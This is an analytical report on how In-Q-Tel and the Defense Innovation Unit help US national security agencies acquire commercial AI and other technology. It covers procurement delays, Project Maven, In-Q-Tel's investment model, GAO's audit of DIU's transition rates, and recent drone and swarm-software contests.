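# The Defense Innovation Unit and In-Q-Tel as models and warnings for government use of commercial AI

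## Why governments struggle to buy commercial AI, and who proposes these two organisations as models

In-Q-Tel and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) bring technology from commercial companies, many of them start-ups, into US national security agencies. In-Q-Tel is a private non-profit company that has served the CIA since 1999 and now receives money from other agencies too. It invests in firms whose technology these agencies need. DIU is an office of the US Department of Defense (DOD), also called the Pentagon. It opened in 2015 as DIUx and dropped the "x", for "experimental", in 2018. It pays companies for prototypes that adapt commercial technology to a military problem. Both organisations give agencies an alternative to the government's ordinary purchasing rules, which are slow and which many technology companies refuse to accept. Writers on defence policy now cite them when discussing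 how a state should obtain AI, since private companies lead its development.

That dependence on companies is fairly new. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) lists nuclear technology, GPS and the internet as products of government programmes that later spread to civilian markets. The Pentagon tried to develop AI the same way. Its research agency, DARPA, spent over $1 billion on military AI between 1983 and 1993, but the effort was cancelled because progress was slower than planned. The private sector now accounts for three-quarters of US research and development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Innovation Ecosystem* (2026), and the Pentagon's task is now largely to buy and adapt technology.

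### A system built for ships and aircraft

Most US government purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook for how agencies advertise what they want, compare offers, settle a price and audit the supplier. For a major weapon, Pentagon officials must also establish a need, compare ways of meeting it in a study called an analysis of alternatives, fix the requirements, secure money, choose a contractor, and test the result before any unit relies on it. This long sequence makes sense for a submarine because the state is the only customer, no company will build one without a contract, and the navy may have to live with a design mistake for decades.

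Software developers, by contrast, release an early version, watch people use it and revise it. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Its *Draft Final Report* (2021) describes the Pentagon's practices as "rigid, sequential processes" that inhibit the early and continuous testing AI needs.

The usual measure of the gap comes from two studies that the Congressional Research Service compared. An internal study in 2017 found that the Pentagon took 91 months on average to get from the analysis of alternatives to initial operational capability, the point at which a first unit can use the system. According to the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, commercial companies typically deliver a software product in six to nine months. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 91 months cover the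 development of a whole system and presumably include a good deal of hardware, while the six to nine months cover one delivery of a product that the company will keep changing. Even so, an AI model picked at the start of an average programme would be more than seven years old when troops first used it.

Delay and paperwork also affect who bids. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 12 US commercial companies in 2017 why they chose not to do business with the Pentagon. All 12 cited the complexity of the acquisition process. Some also named unstable budgets, long contracting timelines, contract terms peculiar to the government, and inexperienced contracting staff. GAO picked firms that had already stayed away, so its findings don't show how common such firms are. Intellectual property is another grievance, because the Pentagon has pressed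 suppliers for unlimited rights to their data and software, which may be nearly all that a software company owns. NSCAI thought it "economically irrational for many startups to even try". The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, took a similar view in 2023. It repeated that view in *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* (2025), saying that a risk-averse culture makes it "nearly impossible" for companies outside the traditional defence industry to contribute.

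Congress allows agencies to buy outside the FAR through other transaction (OT) agreements. These are legally binding, but the agency and the company negotiate the terms afresh, without most of the standard clauses. The name comes from the statute, which lets the Pentagon enter into transactions other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. The Congressional Research Service describes the authority as a way to speed up research, prototyping and production, and DIU has built its buying process on OT agreements.

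A fast agreement for a prototype does not settle who will pay for the finished product in quantity. That money normally has to come from an established military programme, whose managers asked for their budget long before the prototype existed. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) describes how, when no programme has funds waiting, the technology stalls or its sponsors abandon it before anyone can try it in realistic conditions. People in the field call this gap between a working prototype and funded, large-scale use the "valley of death". The commissioners later added that the Pentagon allocates its resources by a process nearly identical to the one it adopted in 1961. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reports that the Air Force innovation office AFWERX awarded 1,436 pilot contracts in the 2020 fiscal year alone. Start-ups took such awards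 as proof of a market and hired defence teams. They then found that pilots rarely led to production contracts, and their investors pushed them back towards commercial customers.

Some of the difficulty would remain no matter how quickly the government signed contracts. An air force can use an airline's software for predicting engine repairs after small adjustments to the data. Self-driving vehicles are harder to adapt because commercial developers assume good maps, reliable GPS and paved roads, and an army cannot count on any of these. The Congressional Research Service adds that a failure rate acceptable to civilian users may be far too high for combat, and that sometimes the reverse is true. Faster contracts therefore help much more with commercial AI that is nearly ready for military use than with products that need years of further work.

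### Project Maven

The Pentagon's best-known early attempt to buy AI at commercial speed was Project Maven, which began in April 2017 under Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. Military drones were recording far more video than people could watch, and analysts spent hours searching it for signs of hostile activity. Maven's staff wanted computer-vision software, which recognises objects in images, to screen the video first. They looked at what companies already had before commissioning anything new, partly on the advice of DIUx and In-Q-Tel. By December 2017 they were fielding a commercially acquired prototype in combat, and the military later used Maven's algorithms to identify insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria.

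Maven took eight months against an average of 91, and people have cited it ever since as proof that the Pentagon can move quickly. It is less direct evidence for In-Q-Tel and DIU, whose part in the decision was to advise on where to look. It supports searching the commercial market first, but is little evidence of the merits of In-Q-Tel's investments or DIU's contracts. The project was also a favourable case because it had a single task, plenty of video to work with, and a sponsor near the top of the department.

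Speed did not solve all of Maven's problems. In May 2018 Google's employees persuaded the company to withdraw from the project, which exposed a risk of relying on commercial suppliers that traditional weapons contractors seldom present. Within the military, project members met resistance from colleagues because the new tools disrupted established routines and did not always bring an immediately visible benefit. Critics of the rapid acquisition routes accept that Maven worked but, the Congressional Research Service reports, argue that the department must repeat such results at scale and reform its acquisition system more thoroughly. NSCAI took a similar view, writing that successes usually depend on workarounds and come about "in spite of the system".

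### What the advocates propose

DIU and In-Q-Tel have broad support as models, but less in the best-known texts than their reputation suggests. The Congressional Research Service lists DIU as one of three avenues for rapid acquisition, alongside Project Maven and the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon office that finds new uses for existing weapons and technology. Its analysts describe options for Congress without recommending one. They leave In-Q-Tel out of their discussion of the acquisition process, although elsewhere they count around 140 AI projects at the CIA. They also report a more general argument for commercial buying from some national security experts, who hold that companies take AI products 90 per cent of the way to a usable military application and that it would be irresponsible to spend public money repeating that work.

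NSCAI went further and made recommendations, but DIU has a small place in them. The central passage in its January 2021 draft discusses the Pentagon's innovation organisations as a group. The commissioners wrote that these organisations "have delivered results" but are "uncoordinated and under-resourced". DIU appears there only in a footnote, as the first of four examples, and In-Q-Tel does not appear at all. The commission wanted to change the department around these offices. It proposed that one senior official give them common direction, that the Pentagon adopt proven commercial AI for its administrative work, that contracting staff learn to use the faster agreements, and that Congress and the Pentagon rewrite the budget process to allow for experiments and continuous upgrades. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduces the final report of March 2021, Schmidt and Work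 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 2025 to become ready for AI.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who helped to write Pentagon policy on emerging weapons, argues more generally in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that data, computing power, talent and institutions will decide the contest over AI between the great powers. If rivals can buy or copy much the same technology, the advantage goes to the state whose institutions can put it to use, and a procurement system that takes seven years becomes a military weakness. This is a good reason to fix the way a government adopts AI, but it does not by itself favour doing so through an investment company or a prototyping office.

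Others praise DIU more directly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where Scharre directs studies, has called the Pentagon "woefully behind" the private sector in adopting commercial technologies. CNAS (2024) traces DIU's creation to the realisation that China and others have access to the same technologies. A commission of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, credits DIU with widening the range of firms that work with the military, and proposes a "bridge fund" to carry successful demonstrations across the valley of death. The Defense Innovation Board attributes "meaningful strides" in technology acquisition to methods that DIU and similar offices have pursued. At a House of Representatives hearing in the 2019–20 Congress, one speaker complained that DIU had "a mere $41 million budget".

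In-Q-Tel comes up less often than DIU in this literature, probably because most of it is about the Pentagon and In-Q-Tel developed around the CIA. People in the field still see the two as related. A former general counsel of DIU chaired a panel with Doug Beck, then DIU's director, and Steve Bowsher, In-Q-Tel's chief executive, for the Council on Foreign Relations' public meeting series *Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*.

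By late 2026 DIU's standing had risen, but the underlying complaint about how the Pentagon adopts technology had hardly changed. In January the Secretary of Defense named DIU as one of six organisations to carry out the department's innovation work. The same memorandum called the existing arrangements a "tangle of overlapping organizations" with a "maze of competing front doors", and the department's own directory lists 294 innovation entities. The Congressional Research Service, in a brief that does not mention In-Q-Tel, reports that defence experts still doubt whether the Pentagon adopts technology at the necessary speed and scale. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) records the same concern among the department's leaders. The number of innovation entities is perhaps the most useful figure for a government thinking of copying DIU, because a special office is easy to found, and a department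 that founds one for each new frustration may end up with another bureaucracy for companies to navigate.

CNAS (2026) argues that the Pentagon's future in AI may depend more on commercial infrastructure, such as computing capacity, chips and energy, than on models, because a lead in model performance is unlikely to last. If so, funding prototypes and investing in start-ups will meet only part of the Pentagon's needs.

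### Industry's place on the commission

NSCAI's chair, Eric Schmidt, had been chief executive of Google. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain U.S. dominance* also lists commissioners from Oracle, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon. These companies stood to gain from the commission's advice that the Pentagon embrace commercial AI and spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research. The commission also called a $40 billion national investment a "modest down payment". Schmidt had also chaired the Defense Innovation Board until 2020. In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, Gilman Louie, and its chief executive at the time, Christopher Darby, were both commissioners.

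In the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners point to their mixed backgrounds and bipartisan agreement. That is a fair defence, and Congress could hardly have staffed a commission on AI without people from the industry, but people with a shared interest can also agree. A better defence is that the evidence for the commission's diagnosis comes from outside the commission. The 91-month figure is from an internal study of the Pentagon's own process, and GAO, which has no commercial stake, heard the 12 companies' complaints a year before Congress created NSCAI. The early legislative results also do not look much like a favour to suppliers. In the House Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Representative James Langevin said that the commission's first recommendations had led to 13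 provisions of law, most of them about the government's own AI workforce.

This supports the claim that procurement is slow better than it supports the proposed remedy. Slow procurement is as much a reason to hire engineers and build more inside government as it is to buy faster, and people who have spent their careers selling software might underrate the option of building. To its credit, NSCAI did propose software teams at each of the military's combatant commands and an academy to train digital staff. The objection still mostly applies to the spending figures, because neither the 91 months nor GAO's interviews can show how much commercial AI a government should buy.

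## How In-Q-Tel invests for intelligence agencies

In the 1950s and 1960s the CIA drove the development of the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites. By 1998 its senior officials believed the agency had fallen behind private companies in information technology and that few people in Silicon Valley knew what it needed. Ruth David, the agency's deputy director for science and technology, had proposed a new kind of partnership with industry. A small working group turned her idea into a plan with help from a consulting firm and a law firm. The group spent four months testing the idea with investors, executives and members of Congress.

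The group considered several models, including DARPA, federally funded research centres and private venture capital firms. *Washington Goes to Sand Hill Road* (Osama, 2008) reports that the group found none of them fully met the CIA's needs and recommended a hybrid. According to *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (Molzahn, 2003), the group objected to a purely government body mainly because it doubted that one could react quickly enough to changes in commercial technology. A private company could ignore civil service rules and offer start-ups the kind of deal they already understood.

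Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin, set up the new company as Peleus. It soon became In-Q-It and, in January 2000, In-Q-Tel. Sources give different months for its founding because they treat different events as the start. The certificate of incorporation dates from 16 February 1999, the first CIA contract came in March, and the charter agreement followed in July.

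### Who decides and who keeps the money

The charter agreement runs for five years and sets the general terms between the CIA and In-Q-Tel. A shorter contract, now annual, provides the money and describes the work. The CIA modelled the arrangement on the Pentagon's other transaction (OT) agreements. The agency's account, *In-Q-Tel: A New Partnership Between the CIA and the Private Sector*, stresses that In-Q-Tel does not need approval for individual deals. Companies, or In-Q-Tel itself, can own the resulting inventions, while the government keeps the right to use them for its own purposes.

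In-Q-Tel has no shareholders, so when an investment makes money, it keeps the returns and spends them on its own work. The CIA hoped these returns would gradually reduce the need for public funds, but that has not happened on any great scale. German (2025) found in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* that In-Q-Tel held roughly $1 billion in assets and still received around $100 million a year from taxpayers.

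Journalists usually call In-Q-Tel a venture capital firm. It prefers "strategic investor", a term for companies that invest in start-ups mainly to get access to their technology. In the slides *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA* (2014), the lawyer Jeffrey Smith traces its design to the investment groups of Intel, Motorola and Disney. The term fits In-Q-Tel's aims, because its managers judge a deal by whether an agency uses the product. But In-Q-Tel operates more like a venture capital firm, and in its slides, In-Q-Tel (2026) compares the government agencies to limited partners, the outside investors who supply a venture fund's money.

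### A deal from start to finish

A deal begins with a problem that an agency needs to solve. In the early years, a CIA office of 13 people, the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, asked staff across the agency what they needed, ranked the answers and removed anything classified. In-Q-Tel could then discuss the list openly with companies. The 2001 list included secure mobile offices, tools for finding information on the web, and internet privacy.

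In-Q-Tel's staff then search the market. They used to receive about 600 business plans a year and fund about ten. According to *Armaments Center partners with IQT to boost national security innovation* (Kowal, 2025), they now meet around 1,000 companies a year. They also call promising firms that have never applied. Before investing, they examine a company's finances and, at much greater length, its technology. One chief executive recalled "a bunch of PhDs sitting in my office for two or three months".

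If the company passes, In-Q-Tel can buy a licence, take shares, pay for a work program, or combine these. Reinert (2013), in *In-Q-Tel*, quotes an example of a work program in which a company has invented an antenna, the CIA needs one that is half the size, and In-Q-Tel pays for the redesign. In 2002 a typical investment was between $500,000 and $2.5 million, with a limit of $5 million over the relationship with a company. About half of the early deals included shares. In-Q-Tel now says it invests $250,000 to $500,000 in deals for shares alone, which give it a small stake and the right to send an observer to board meetings.

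Finally, the agency tries the product and decides whether to buy it. Early pilots normally lasted 12 to 18 months. The CIA created a central fund to pay for them, so offices could test new products without using their own budgets. After a successful pilot, the agency signs a separate contract with the company, either directly or after a limited competition. Because the central fund covers only the pilot, it reduces the funding gap known as the "valley of death" but does not eliminate it.

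Agencies can contribute more than money. When an unmanned communications blimp made by Altaeros tore apart in a demonstration, the agency that wanted it suggested buying stronger fabric from a military supplier, and the next version worked.

### Palantir

In-Q-Tel's best-known investment is Palantir, a data-analysis company. After the attacks of September 2001, its founders, including PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, wanted to adapt PayPal's fraud-detection methods to find terrorists. In-Q-Tel keeps many of its terms private, but if it kept to its 2002 ceiling, it invested no more than $5 million in Palantir. Smith lists Palantir among the companies whose products intelligence agencies had piloted by 2014.

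*The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice study (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), puts Palantir's defence revenue at $15 million in 2011 and $903 million in 2025, an average increase of about 34 per cent a year. In 2025, the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over a decade.

In-Q-Tel does not deserve credit for all of this. A company backed by Thiel could probably have raised a few million dollars elsewhere, and the pilot with intelligence agencies was likely harder to get than the money. The revenue figures also come from defence procurement records, which are a poor measure of how much the CIA itself got from the deal.

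Bounce Imaging, a much smaller company, is better evidence for the model. It sells a throwable ball covered in cameras that lets soldiers or police see into a room before they enter. Before In-Q-Tel invested in 2018, the company had sales of about $1 million a year, mostly to police forces. By 2025 it expected $15 million and had become a regular supplier to US special operations forces. Each device costs more than $5,000 and the market is small, so ordinary venture capitalists had little reason to fund it. The company's chief executive credits In-Q-Tel with the breakthrough into defence work, though he is not a neutral source.

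### How well it works

The first outside review came in 2001 from a panel convened by Business Executives for National Security, a non-profit group. Many of its members were sceptical at first and wondered why the CIA couldn't approach small companies itself, but the panel reported to Congress that the model "makes sense" and that its potential advantage outweighed the risk. Because In-Q-Tel was only two years old, the panel was mostly judging its promise. It found few faults in In-Q-Tel and more in the CIA, where many potential users did not know what In-Q-Tel could do and a new product might need approval from up to six review boards. It also advised In-Q-Tel not to serve other agencies until it had proved itself at the CIA. The CIA responded by setting up its central fund for pilots, and seven pilots were running by early 2002.

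For his master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Government Venture Capital* (2004), Air Force captain Michael Belko interviewed 13 companies in In-Q-Tel's portfolio. Some had not been looking for government customers. Others had a suitable product but could not find the right person in an intelligence agency to show it to. The companies valued In-Q-Tel's technical approval and contacts as well as its money. The interviews are useful evidence of how the model helps companies, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because In-Q-Tel helped arrange them and Belko had no comparison group of similar companies that In-Q-Tel had turned down.

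Smith reported in 2014 that agencies had piloted products from over 70 per cent of In-Q-Tel's 225 companies. A later Aerospace America article, *Not-for-Profit Serves as Strategic Investor to Bridge Government Capability Gaps*, gives a pilot rate of about 70 per cent and an adoption rate of about 50 per cent. In-Q-Tel also claims to have moved some 500 technologies into government. If In-Q-Tel's own figures are right, the adoption rate is impressive for products from young companies. But outsiders cannot check the figures, and the rates do not show whether an agency bought ten licences or rebuilt its work around a product.

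Osama complained in 2008 that people argued about government venture funds from ideology, without rigorously analyzing results. The complaint still seems fair, since there is no study comparing the companies In-Q-Tel funded with similar ones it examined and rejected. In-Q-Tel must hold much of the data for such a study.

### Conflicts of interest, secrecy and picking winners

The most specific criticism concerns trustees' ties to companies In-Q-Tel had funded. In 2016 the Wall Street Journal found that nearly half of the 11 trustees had such ties. According to Business Insider's summary, *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups are under scrutiny*, the newspaper counted at least 17 investments in which a trustee had a financial interest. In three cases a trustee also sat on the company's board.

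In-Q-Tel's rules allowed trustees to recommend companies they had a connection to if they disclosed it to In-Q-Tel and the CIA and then stayed out of the decision. In-Q-Tel replied that it needs trustees with close ties to the technology industry, which makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid. That is a fair point, and the 17 companies are a small share of a portfolio that already held 225 in 2014. But recusal only keeps the trustee out of the decision. The trustee's recommendation can still bring a company to the staff's attention, and In-Q-Tel's backing attracts other investors, which may be worth more to a shareholder than the investment itself. In-Q-Tel could easily publish each disclosure after a deal closes, at least where the investment is not secret.

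Some of In-Q-Tel's investments are secret, as is the total it has invested. German estimated at least $1.8 billion from 25 years of tax filings. These annual filings, which US non-profits must make public, are the main source of information on In-Q-Tel's finances. They show its assets and government grants, and journalists have used them to report its chief executive's pay of about $2 million. Some filings also list particular payments. Dugan (2021) describes one that listed $1.6 million to the encrypted messaging company Wickr for development work, but it did not show what the CIA wanted or whether the agency got it.

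Some of this secrecy can reasonably be defended, because naming a product can reveal to an adversary which tools a spy agency uses. But it fits poorly with the CIA's promise in 2000 that In-Q-Tel would be openly affiliated with the agency and would not start work on products that the government would later classify. Secrecy about the total is also harder to justify than secrecy about a single product.

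A broader objection is that governments should not pick winners with public money. The White House budget office made this objection in 2007 when it cut off Red Planet Capital, a fund that NASA had modelled partly on In-Q-Tel, after about three months. "We don't think the government ought to be investing in venture capital," the office's director said. Reinert argues that the CIA is poorly equipped for a business as risky as venture capital, that public ownership of shares in private companies raises ethical problems, and that investing in firms with foreign operations exposes the government to disputes abroad.

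In-Q-Tel's defenders answer that it usually invests alongside private funds, so it rarely chooses companies alone, and that it supports useful companies whose markets are too small for those funds. In-Q-Tel has also backed foreign companies, though it says it has never invested in a Chinese or Russian one. In The Jerusalem Post's *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*, an executive of the German company credits In-Q-Tel and other US investors with helping it win work from the CIA and FBI. These replies answer much of Reinert's case, but they don't show that the government needs to own shares. Half of In-Q-Tel's early deals involved no shares, and DIU takes no equity at all. A government worried about ownership could keep the work programs and pilots without taking stakes, but it would lose the returns and the observer's seat.

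### What carries over to large AI companies

In-Q-Tel announced its 800th investment in April 2025. In May 2026, its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told Axios that it would make fewer, larger investments in areas such as autonomy and critical infrastructure (*In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage*, 2026). It had about 180 employees at the time. About a dozen people left or lost their jobs in the change. The investor directory F4 Fund lists several AI companies among In-Q-Tel's additions in autumn 2025, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, the chip designer EdgeCortix, and Lila Sciences, which applies AI to research.

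The Pentagon is also using In-Q-Tel more. Under an agreement described in *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026), In-Q-Tel will find and vet companies in six fields, including applied AI, while the department looks for military sponsors to take on their products. Officials want prototypes in field evaluations within 12 months.

In-Q-Tel's money matters little to the largest AI developers. Private investors put $211 billion into AI companies in 2025 and $242 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crunchbase figures collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*. In-Q-Tel's yearly public funding is about one two-thousandth of the 2025 sum. These developers also don't need In-Q-Tel to introduce them to the government, since the Pentagon made agreements directly with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in July 2025. A small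 stake would give an agency little influence over them. An observer on Anthropic's board could not have settled its dispute with the Pentagon over whether the company's terms of use could bar using its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

The investment side of the model still suits small companies that make specialised AI tools for a few government users. For large developers, the useful parts are those that don't involve buying shares: a clear unclassified statement of the problem, engineers who can test a supplier's claims, payment for adapting the product, and a pilot with the people who will use it. In-Q-Tel also briefs agencies on companies it does not fund. Bowsher recalls a CIA science director who valued it for "no surprises", because In-Q-Tel had usually told him about a new technology months before anyone else raised it. A government could buy that service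 without investing in companies, provided it could hire people good enough to do the work.

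## How the Defense Innovation Unit buys prototypes, and what its record shows

Secretary of Defense Ash Carter opened DIU in Mountain View, California, in April 2015. In its first year, it mainly built contacts between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. Carter announced a relaunch in May 2016, and DIU then introduced its own buying process, the commercial solutions opening (CSO). By 2023, DIU's leaders believed that their prototypes had proved the idea but had done little to change what the military used. They blamed the Pentagon's difficulty in buying new technology in quantity. According to GAO, they also admitted that DIU was badly placed to fix this problem. Their new plan, "DIU 3.0", was to pursue projects that met the military's most serious needs and could go into large-scale production.

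To support the plan, Congress raised DIU's funding from $185 million in the 2023 fiscal year to $983 million in 2024, including $589 million for a new budget line to help get products into use. Congress also wrote into law that DIU's director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense.

### From problem statement to production

A project starts when a military organisation, which DIU calls a partner, brings it a problem. DIU's staff check that companies already sell something relevant and then publish a short, broad description of the problem. They avoid detailed requirements so that companies will suggest approaches the military has not considered.

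The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) sets out the current rules in *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026). A company first sends a brief on its technology and finances, with a recommended limit of five pages or 15 slides. This stage takes about ten days. Officials judge each brief on its own merits and invite a few companies to pitch. At the pitch, a company gives a rough price and schedule and states any limits on the government's use of its intellectual property. DIU then asks the most promising companies for a full proposal and negotiates an other transaction (OT) agreement with them. Companies can propose their own standard licence terms. DIU aims to sign within 60 to 90 days of receiving a proposal.

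The company then has 12 to 24 months to build and test the prototype. The programme manager and the agreements officer decide in writing whether it has succeeded. They can approve it if it met the main technical goals, satisfied measures set in the agreement, or produced an unexpectedly good result that justifies production. If DIU held a competition for the prototype, the government can negotiate a production contract with the same company without holding another.

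This last step is probably the main attraction for a start-up, since a small contest can lead to a large contract. The government takes on more risk, because it chooses a possible long-term supplier based on a few slides and a pitch. DIU can reduce that risk by paying several companies to try different approaches.

DIU and its partner agencies shared the cost of Harmonious Rook, an AI project to detect deliberate interference with GPS. The Air Force and other agencies wanted to know whether commercial data could reveal such interference. DIU found several companies that analyse location data, many of which had never worked for the government, and signed four agreements. By the end of the 2023 fiscal year, DIU and its partners had committed $8.3 million. DIU paid almost 65 per cent of the cost of one agreement, partly because a partner with an urgent need did not have its money ready. It paid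 less than 15 per cent of another.

Officials said that by November 2024 three of the four prototypes were supplying data to military operations. GAO's summary of the project mentions no production contract, so a DIU prototype can be useful before it moves into production, which DIU calls a transition. The partner also told GAO that without DIU it would have struggled to choose a supplier because the AI industry was changing so fast.

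### The GAO audit

GAO's February 2025 audit covers 450 prototype awards from the 2016 to 2023 fiscal years, with about $1.7 billion legally committed. Partner organisations supplied more than 90 per cent of that money. By DIU's count, 62 of the agreements had moved to production.

Sixty-two is about 14 per cent of 450, but DIU reported a transition rate of 51 per cent. Its rate is higher because it leaves out projects in which no company has finished a prototype, and because it counts by project, although one project can include several agreements. In a project to replace a small Navy underwater drone, for example, two companies completed prototypes and one won a production contract. DIU's method counts that as one success from one project rather than one from two agreements.

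The 14 per cent figure is too harsh a measure of DIU's record because many of the 450 prototypes were still under way. DIU made 171 of the awards in the last two years of the period, and few of those could have reached production by its end. Excluding them raises the share to about 22 per cent. It is also reasonable for DIU to test several products and buy only the best. But the 51 per cent figure overstates a start-up's chances, because a project can succeed while most of the companies in it get nothing further.

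DIU's later figures have the same gap. In his prepared testimony (Beck, 2025, *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*), Doug Beck, DIU's director at the time, reported 13 more transitions in the 2024 fiscal year.

| | To September 2023 | To September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype awards | 450 | 531 |
| Agreements moved to production | 62 | 75 |
| Share of all awards | 14% | 14% |
| Rate reported by DIU | 51% | 56% |

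A transition can also be quite small. The Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2023 Annual Report* counts any resulting production or service contract with a US government body as a transition. Its examples include listings in a government purchasing catalogue and contracts that set terms for future orders, neither of which guarantees many sales. The $5.5 billion DIU gives for its production contracts is their combined ceiling, the most the government could spend under them. Actual military purchases would be a better measure of DIU's effect.

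Some transitions clearly matter. The company Teleidoscope took 18 months to build an AI system that helps cameras identify aircraft around Washington, replacing equipment near the end of its life. Even in this case, DIU credits a separate Pentagon fund, which contributed $16.77 million, with bringing the new cameras into service several years sooner.

GAO also found that about 85 per cent of DIU's awards missed its 90-day goal, and that the average award took 172 days. That is still quick by Pentagon standards, but a start-up that plans for 90 days has to pay its staff for nearly three months more. GAO started the clock when DIU received a company's proposal, so the figure leaves out the time spent defining the problem. For one project, a communications network linking government and commercial satellites, officials said they had worked with industry for years beforehand. DIU officials told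 GAO they would keep the goal as an ideal but did not expect to meet it soon.

The most serious finding was that DIU could not tell whether DIU 3.0 was working. It had planned to set measurable goals by February 2024 and still had none that September. Under the previous strategy, only two of its five performance goals had proper targets, and both of those goals were about speed. DIU had no consistent target for transitions, the result that companies and their investors care about most.

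DIU has a better record on attracting new suppliers. Beck told Congress that 32 per cent of its awards had gone to first-time Pentagon vendors. In the 2024 fiscal year it received 2,436 proposals and made 81 awards, about one for every 30 proposals. A simpler process therefore seems to bring in some companies that would otherwise stay away.

### DIU's replies

DIU agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations. DefenseScoop's *Watchdog spotlights need for clear metrics to assess DIU’s impacts* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the unit was already placing staff in military commands and rethinking how it measured success. In May 2025 DIU told GAO that a working group would set numerical targets and deadlines, which would appear in DIU's assessment for fiscal year 2026. GAO's online tracker lists all six recommendations as open.

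Beck also pointed to faster projects under DIU 3.0. DIU put $15 million from its new budget line into small drones for Army companies, which have up to 200 soldiers. The Army went from the idea to the first deliveries in six months, while Beck said one of the Pentagon's existing fast routes takes two to five years on average. A single project is weak evidence about the whole strategy, but it shows the value of money an office can spend without waiting for the next budget.

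The largest test of DIU 3.0 was Replicator, a programme the Pentagon launched in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. DIU chaired the working group that carried it out and used the CSO to find small uncrewed boats. Beck said in May 2025 that deliveries would begin that summer, which left little time before the August deadline. About 75 per cent of the programme's suppliers were nontraditional defence contractors, a legal category meant for firms that do little ordinary defence work.

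### New leaders and a turn to drones

Beck resigned in August 2025. *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns* (Albon, 2025) reported that the reasons were unclear and that DIU declined to comment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then served as acting director. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put Michael in charge of the department's innovation organisations, including DIU, and appointed Owen West to lead the unit. West had worked at Goldman Sachs and served as an assistant secretary of defense.

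It is not entirely clear how much authority this gave Michael over DIU. West (2026) wrote in his testimony, *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, that DIU follows the technology chief's strategic direction but keeps the legal status that gives its director a direct line to the Secretary. The same reorganisation made DIU a "field activity", a more permanent kind of Pentagon body.

West then cut DIU's seven technology portfolios to three. DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’* (2026) lists them as drones and autonomous warfare, "kill webs" that connect sensors and commanders through networks and commercial satellites, and "10x" technologies that promise a very large improvement in price, speed or capability. AI used to have its own portfolio and is now supposed to be part of all three. That makes sense if most military AI is used in drones or command networks,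 but an AI tool for logistics or maintenance may be harder to fit into one of the three portfolios.

West also promised to publish scorecards covering the speed of contracting, the products in use and the savings. If DIU attaches targets to them, the scorecards would address much of GAO's criticism. The measure West stresses most, the cost of killing an enemy, suits attack drones but would be little help in judging a project like Harmonious Rook.

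The emphasis on drones has led to much larger purchases. DIU helps run the Drone Dominance Program, which has $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months. Companies compete in four rounds, and experienced military operators choose the winners. After the second round, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The contest also exposed the commercial supply chain's reliance on Chinese-made parts. Most of the start-ups competing for $300 million in contracts failed to meet a ban on those parts, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*.

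Some of the largest AI developers are involved in DIU's contest for software to control drone swarms. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into orders for many different drones. DIU ran it as a prize contest instead of a CSO and gave companies 12 days to enter. Those selected face a series of increasingly difficult tests, and any company that fails one is eliminated.

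OpenAI is taking part through a partner, Applied Intuition. OpenAI's model translates voice commands into digital instructions and does not fly the drones or control weapons, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Provides Voice Command AI for Pentagon Drone Swarm Competition* (2026). Several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translation because they worried about building it into weapons, The Decoder reports. The limit is sensible, but a drone that correctly follows a mistranslated order can still go to the wrong place.

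Anthropic also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google's entry was among the successful ones, but that the company withdrew in February 2026 after an internal ethics review. DIU can evidently attract companies that don't need In-Q-Tel's investments, probably because they hope for the contracts that follow, but it cannot make them stay. The contest was still running in November, and the Pentagon said it would publish the results at the end (Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026)).

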